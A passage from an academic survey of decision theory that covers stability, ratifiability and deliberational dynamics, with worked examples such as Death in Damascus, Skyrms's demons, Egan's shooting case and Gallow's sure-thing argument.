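| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A′ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Reaching with the left hand is stable. Reaching with the right hand (A′) is not even weakly stable, because taking box 2 is better on the supposition of A′ and no chain of preferences leads from box 2 back to A′. Yet she would get the same thing from box 1 with either hand. If she thinks, before choosing, that the prize is in box 1 with probability 0.7, reaching with either hand has a causal expected utility of 0.7 and taking box 2 has 0.3. Harper's rule still requires her to use her left hand rather than her right.

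It is easy to see here why Rabinowicz calls heeding stability "wishful acting." The agent knows that using her left hand doesn't put the prize in box 1. It would only make her more confident that the prize is there. If she insists on the left hand for that reason, she is choosing an act for the belief that goes with it, much as a wishful thinker holds a belief because it is pleasant.

A defender could reply that the hands do differ, because if she uses her right hand she will immediately think she should have taken box 2. That is true, but using her left hand would have gotten her the same contents from the same box and spared her only the regret.

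Rabinowicz offers a different principle, retrievability, which respects both dominance and indifference. Retrievability and full stability each entail moderate stability, but neither entails the other. In the case of the two hands, using the right hand is not even weakly stable, so it is not retrievable. Because retrievability respects indifference, it must treat the hands alike, so using the left hand is not retrievable either, although it is fully stable.

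### Stable theories and the sure-thing principle

Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, applies the word "stable" to decision theories rather than options. A stable theory ranks all the options using only the payoff of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. Leaning towards an option changes neither of these, so it cannot change the ranking. Evidential decision theory is stable, but causal decision theory is not, since its advice to the man in Damascus depends on which way he is leaning. Harper's rule isn't stable either, because it uses before-choice probabilities to choose among the stable options.

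A stable theory is attractive because it never permits an option that becomes impermissible as soon as the agent chooses it. Gallow uses three doors to illustrate what can happen without stability. Door P pays $100 and door X loses $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would choose X, and nothing otherwise. If she is more than about 99% sure that she will choose X, causal decision theory requires her to choose Q. But she has no reason to choose X, and if she doesn't, Q is certain to be empty. This case is awkward for anyone who evaluates options using the agent's probabilities before she chooses, because Q looks best only to an agent who is nearly certain that she will lose $100.

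Stable theories have a drawback of their own, which Gallow states in terms of Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that the world will end tonight. If it ends, nobody will pay, so betting and not betting are equally good in that case, and the agent need only compare them on the supposition that the world survives. More generally, let A and B be two options, and let E be something the agent's choice doesn't influence. If A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, then A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B on the supposition that E is true. A weaker version applies only when A and B have the same outcome whenever E is false. Causal decision theory satisfies both versions.

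Weirich's rule violates even the weaker version. Suppose that in Death in Damascus the book is infallible, survival is worth 1 and the two cities tie. Suppose also that Death may have already pardoned the man, which would be worth 10 in either city. The probability of a pardon is 0.5 if he stays and 0 if he flees, though his choice has no influence on it. Given that he stays, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 5.5. Given that he flees, staying is worth 1 and fleeing 0. Both cities are weakly stable, and the rule selects staying because staying is worth 5 given that he stays, while fleeing is worth 0 given that he flees. The sure-thing principle implies that he should ignore the pardon, which leaves the cities tied.

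Gallow proves that every plausible stable theory violates the principle somewhere. The proof requires a complete and transitive ranking and two further assumptions. The first is that an option is irrational if, for some fixed amount, it always pays less than that amount and every other option always pays more. This is weaker than a ban on dominated acts, and one-boxers can accept it, because no single amount separates the payoffs of the two choices in Newcomb's problem. The second is that, for risk-neutral agents, a theory should treat an expected payoff like a known payoff of the same size. It follows that only the table of scores on each supposed choice matters.

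Another variant of Death in Damascus shows how the contradiction arises. The book is infallible, but whatever the man does, there is a 0.1 probability that Death has ignored it and gone to Aleppo.

| Supposed choice | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Flee | 1 | 0 |

If Death ignored the book, staying is better. If he followed it, staying and leaving tie because the cities are symmetrical. By the sure-thing principle, staying is better overall.

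But the principle also implies that the cities tie. A state like the pardon, which has the same value in either city, doesn't affect what the man should do, but it rescales both scores in a row and adds the same amount to each. So a stable theory that satisfies the principle must rank the cities the same way after any such change. Subtracting 0.1 from both scores in the top row and dividing by 0.8 turns them into 0 and 1. The table is then symmetrical, so staying can no longer be better than fleeing.

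Gallow also proves a version that uses only the weaker sure-thing principle. It replaces the assumption about irrational options with a stronger one: if an option always yields less than some fixed amount and all the others always yield more, an agent may delete it and choose as if it had never been available. Causal decision theory breaks this rule in the case of the three doors, where deleting X changes the option it recommends from Q to P.

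A defender could escape by giving up the complete ranking or by treating expected payoffs differently from known ones. Gallow also wants a stable theory, but thinks we should keep the assumptions and give up the sure-thing principle. Those who demand only stable options have to give it up as well, because their verdict about the two hands already violates the weaker version. If the prize is in box 2, both hands come out of box 1 empty, so that case is left out of the comparison. If the prize is in box 1, both hands get it. The principle therefore permits the woman to use either hand, and anyone who still forbids the right one must explain why a state where both hands come out empty should count in favour of the left.

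## What happens when agents update on their own inclinations?

Rabinowicz advised the man in Damascus to go by the beliefs he has before choosing. If he leans towards staying, those beliefs favour fleeing. But he can work this out, and then he will expect to flee. That expectation is evidence that Death is in Aleppo, so his beliefs change before he has chosen.

### The loop

Brian Skyrms modelled this process in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, breaks it into four steps:

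1. The agent calculates each option's causal expected utility from her current beliefs.
2. She becomes more confident that she will choose the option that scores best, and less confident about the others.
3. She adjusts her probabilities for the states to fit.
4. She repeats the first three steps until nothing changes.

Many rules would do for step 2. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives a simple one:

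new P(A) = old P(A) × U(A) / average U

The average weights each option's score by the probability of choosing it, and the worst possible payoff counts as zero.

Skyrms's mean demon illustrates the rule. He charges the agent 50 for act 1 or 100 for act 2 if he predicted it. Adding 100 to every payoff makes the worst one zero. Since the demon is never wrong, her probability that he predicted act 1 equals her probability of doing it. If she starts at 0.5, act 1 scores 75, act 2 scores 50 and the average is 62.5, so her new probability for act 1 is 0.5 × 75 / 62.5 = 0.6.

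| Round | Probability of act 1 | Score of act 1 | Score of act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 68.2 | 63.6 |
| 3 | 0.652 | 67.4 | 65.2 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The loop leads her to the tie already described, in which act 1 has probability 2/3.

The 2/3 is the probability she assigns to doing act 1, not an instruction to do it two times out of three. Given that belief, neither act is better, and Joyce concludes that she may do either, or toss a coin of any bias. Yet she is certain that she will be penalised 50 if she does act 1 and 100 if she does act 2. An evidential decision theorist would therefore choose act 1. A causal decision theorist replies that the demon has already fixed the penalties, and that she can't tell which act he has penalised.

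### The twins at the fork again

The same loop makes trouble for Rabinowicz's two travellers, although the calculation is not his. X gave probability 0.7 to Y's going left and 0.9 to a match, with 0.05 for each other road. If q is the probability that X will decide on left, then

0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.7

and q is about 0.76. His probabilities of going straight and right come out at about 0.06 and 0.18. So X expects to go left, although by the same beliefs right scores 0.70 and left only 0.30. He can consistently believe this if he hasn't done the sum, or if he doubts that he will act on it. A man who has foolishly gone left time after time might well doubt it. But an X who foresees that he will follow causal expected utility cannot keep the 0.7.

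If X applies Joyce's rule, his probability of going left falls from 0.76 to 0.74, 0.68 and 0.63, then settles at about 0.56, with the remaining 0.44 on going right. At that point he gives 0.525 to Y's going left, and left and right both score 0.525. Going straight, the only ratifiable option, scores −0.45. X would stick with going straight if he were already certain he would do it, but it scores best only when he gives it a probability above about 0.76, and he starts at 0.06. By Skyrms's lemma, an agent with enough self-knowledge is certain to choose a stable option. The lemma doesn't apply at the tie between left and right because X doesn't know how he will break it.

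Rabinowicz can no longer say that X must go right, at least if X trusts himself to follow the theory. But he keeps the more important claim that left and right are both permissible at the tie, although neither is stable, and that the stability of going straight doesn't count in its favor.

The result is worse for Jeffrey, who had argued that people act on the beliefs they hold at the end of deliberation. If X deliberates in this way, his final beliefs permit him to take either unratifiable road but not the ratifiable one. A defender could point out that X will expect only 0.15 after picking left, or 0.05 after picking right, when he could have expected 0.40 by going straight. But those are evidential expected values, and Jeffrey devised his maxim because he no longer trusted them as a guide.

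### Can a deliberator predict her own choice?

The loop requires the agent to have option probabilities, which are probabilities for the options she is still choosing among. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that she should have none. Rabinowicz defended option probabilities in his 2002 paper *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* He noted that the ban would extend to any event that the options are evidence about, since the probability of such an event can fix the probability of an option, as X's 0.7 fixed his 0.76. If Spohn and Levi are right, X cannot have the 0.7 either.

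Spohn used betting to argue that an agent has no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. If she had them, they should show in the odds at which she would bet on those acts. Suppose that A is worth 4 less to her than B. A bet on A that costs 10 and returns 15 would gain her 5, which makes A the better choice. A bet that costs 4 and returns 6 offers the same odds but would gain her only 2, which leaves B better. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain rather than the odds, so no odds can measure her probability of doing A. Rabinowicz replied that she would accept the larger bet only if she were sure of doing A afterwards, and that betting on an act is not yet deciding to do it. He granted that offering a bet can change the probability it was meant to measure, but concluded only that bets are sometimes a bad measure.

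In Levi's argument, which also uses a bet, an agent who prefers A to B can accept a bet on A and then do A. She loses nothing by this even if the bet costs as much as it returns, so her betting odds imply that she is certain she will do A. Levi also held that an option is not open to an agent who is certain she won't take it. B is therefore not open to her, and in general only rational options ever would be, so a theory of rational choice would have no open options to rule out. Rabinowicz objected that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them alone. For example, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve.

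Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answered that someone who considers the bet alone, unsure whether she will do A, no longer treats A as up to her and is predicting instead of deliberating. He also said that his argument assumes that probabilities are betting rates. Since Rabinowicz rejects that assumption, the argument from bets cannot settle their disagreement.

Spohn's simpler complaint was that option probabilities have no use, because an agent picks the best act however likely she is to do it. Rabinowicz answered that the probabilities do no harm, and that an agent who yesterday had good evidence about what she would choose doesn't lose it by starting to deliberate. He added that they can save her from spending time on an option that is unattractive and unlikely, and that they explain the instability in Death in Damascus, where each new inclination gives the man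 a reason to reverse it. Spohn replied privately that decision theory is not a theory of how deliberation proceeds. Levi allowed that a deliberator could have such probabilities but called them "a useless epiphenomenon", since she must not use them to calculate expected values. He accepted the consequence that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, is not a proper decision problem.

That is a serious drawback, and Rabinowicz has the stronger argument here. But his best example also counts against his earlier advice, because if the man's inclinations keep changing his beliefs about Death, it is no longer obvious which of those beliefs he should act on.

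Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is verbal, because Joyce treats as a kind of belief what Frank Ramsey would have treated as an intention. They find agreement on a deeper point, that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce calls this evidential autonomy. By that principle, X need not defer to his long record of going left, which was the main support for his 0.76.

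Hieronymi (2026, draft) goes further in *Prediction and Decision*, arguing that an agent can even be certain what she will choose before she decides. An agent may fully trust a friend who predicts that the agent will adopt a child, and still have to decide whether to adopt. She is certain of the outcome but also thinks it depends on her decision. If that is possible, Levi was wrong to infer that an option is closed to an agent who is certain she won't take it. In Hieronymi's cases, however, the prediction agrees with the agent's reasons, whereas X's prediction conflicts with his reasons.

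### Egan's challenge

In 2007 Andy Egan used unstable problems as counterexamples to causal decision theory. Joyce puts numbers on one of them. A woman is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him would be worth 10 to her, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. By her starting beliefs, shooting scores

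0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

so causal decision theory seems to require it. Yet two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and on the supposition that she shoots, shooting scores about −17. Egan thought it plainly irrational to shoot.

Joyce replies that she may not yet act on the score of 2. She is like a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she has face down. An agent should act on her expected utilities only when they reflect all the free evidence about what her acts would cause. Finding that shooting scores best makes the woman more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. She must keep taking this into account until the probability of the lesion reaches 0.25. Both acts then score 0, and she may do either. If the lesion stays as strongly linked to shooting as it was at the start, her probability of shooting at that point is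 about 0.32.

The reply depends on her calculation being evidence about the lesion. If a chance device produced the lesion at the moment of choice, her calculation would not be evidence about it, and Joyce agrees that she should then shoot. At the fork, X's calculation is evidence about his twin's choice, provided that his twin reasons as he does.

Frank Arntzenius had given Egan a similar answer in 2008, but for a different reason. He held that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, and must therefore always be at the point where the loop stops. He counted her divided state of belief as a mixed act, which she would not regret. Joyce rejects the ban on regret. At the tie the woman knows that she will regret shooting if she shoots, but she gives only a 25% chance to having the lesion, which is what would warrant the regret. Her expected utilities already include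 that chance, so penalizing shooting for being unratifiable would count it twice. This is very close to Rabinowicz's reply about X's regret, which also depended on a later belief that the agent doesn't yet trust. Joyce and Rabinowicz disagree about whether she may act on the beliefs she starts with, which Joyce does not allow while free evidence remains.

Armendt drops that condition. He holds that causal decision theory evaluates the options correctly at every moment, by the agent's beliefs at that moment, and that Egan was wrong to hold the theory to its first verdict after the woman's beliefs had changed. If she has to act early, because time runs out or thinking takes too much effort, she should do what scores best then. If she can see where the loop is heading, she can stop deliberating and just pick. This is the closest of the three views to Rabinowicz's, and it implies that X should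 still go right if he has to choose before he has had time to reflect on his own calculation.

A tie between options is harder to accept when a safe option is also available. In a problem that Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published in 2019, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor put $100 in B if he foresaw her taking A, $100 in A if he foresaw her taking B, and $50 in each box if he foresaw her taking the envelope. Whatever she believes, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, so the loop drives the probability of taking the envelope to zero. Yet people who take a box mostly get nothing. Solomon suggests that the envelope appeals because of ordinary risk aversion, which a causal theory can allow for by giving less weight to the chance of the better outcomes. Under one such weighting, if she gives each box prediction a probability of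 0.25 and the envelope prediction 0.5, each box scores 31.25 and the envelope 40. But if she is nearly sure that the predictor foresaw the envelope, the boxes score higher, so risk aversion permits taking the envelope but doesn't require it.

### When the loop has nowhere to stop

Joyce and Arntzenius both need a point at which the agent can stop deliberating. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, doubts that there always is one. On his view, indecision is a distinct state that leads to one act or another as if by chance, and someone might predict which. Suppose Death can predict this, and that dying is worth −10 and surviving 0. A man evenly divided between the cities is certain to die, so his indecision is worth −10. But he doesn't know where Death is, so by his own beliefs a firm decision for either city would be worth −5. He should therefore stop being undecided, but as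 soon as he decides on a city, the other one looks better.

The case is clearest if Death is right only 60% of the time about firm decisions but always right about acts that result from indecision. A firm choice then gives the man a 40% chance of living, and dithering gives him none. It seems obvious both that he should choose and that no choice is ratifiable. A commenter on the post objected that a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium even if indecision is added as a third option. That equilibrium gives each city probability one half and indecision zero. But this state is hard to distinguish from indecision, so the theory would require and forbid the same thing.

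Schwarz leaves open what to say. He considers that every option might be forbidden, that decision theory might be silent, or that some backup rule might take over. He also wonders whether such a rule should apply when a ratifiable option exists but looks terrible. In his example, the god Dionysos is likely to have predicted whether a man will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs:

| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
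|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Only Homs is ratifiable. Schwarz is tempted to call going there crazy, though he can also imagine defending it the way people defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Rabinowicz's rule yields an answer here without any addition. Given the man's current beliefs, Homs is the best choice only if he thinks the probability that Dionysos predicted it is more than about 0.65.

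### Can deliberation reconcile the two theories?

Some philosophers hoped that deliberation would make evidential and causal decision theory agree. Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a common cause of the choice and the state can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If she knows these, her act gives her no further evidence about the state, and both theories assign the act the same expected value.

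Skyrms proved that from some starting points deliberation cannot bring this about, provided that conditional probabilities change continuously and the agent never exposes herself to a set of bets on which she is sure to lose. His counterexample is the nice demon, who never errs and pays 1 for act 1 or 2 for act 2 if he predicted that act. An agent who is certain that the demon is right cannot come to doubt it without exposing herself to such bets, so the acts' evidential expected values stay at 1 and 2. But if she ends up certain of doing act 1, their causal expected utilities are 1 and 0.

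In Simon Huttegger's more recent proposal, which Khan examines, the evidential link between acts and states weakens as the agent deliberates. She shifts towards the act with the higher evidential expected value, while the probabilities of a state given each act move closer together. This works for Newcomb's problem. One-boxing has the higher evidential value only while the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001 (1,000 divided by 1,000,000). As the gap closes, it must fall below that figure whatever path it takes, and from then on two-boxing has the higher value.

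In Death in Damascus the size of the gap doesn't decide the matter. Let survival be worth 10 and the journey cost 1, and write s and f for the probability that Death is in Aleppo given staying and given fleeing. Staying has an evidential value of 10s and fleeing one of 9 − 10f, so they are equal when

s + f = 0.9

With a book that is 90% accurate, s is 0.1 and f is 0.9, so their sum is 1. If the two probabilities approach each other at the same rate, the sum stays at 1 and both end at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the man becomes certain that he will stay. If the sum had started below 0.9, he would have become certain that he would flee. A causal deliberator who keeps trusting the book ends up with the two options tied and a probability of about 0.44 of fleeing.

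Khan shows that the evidential deliberator could reach the same tie by a different path, but only if the two processes ran at exactly the right relative speeds. Once the evidential link is gone, the two theories agree about what anyone with the resulting beliefs should do. But the proposal doesn't ensure that an evidential and a causal deliberator who start with the same beliefs about Death's book will end with the same beliefs.
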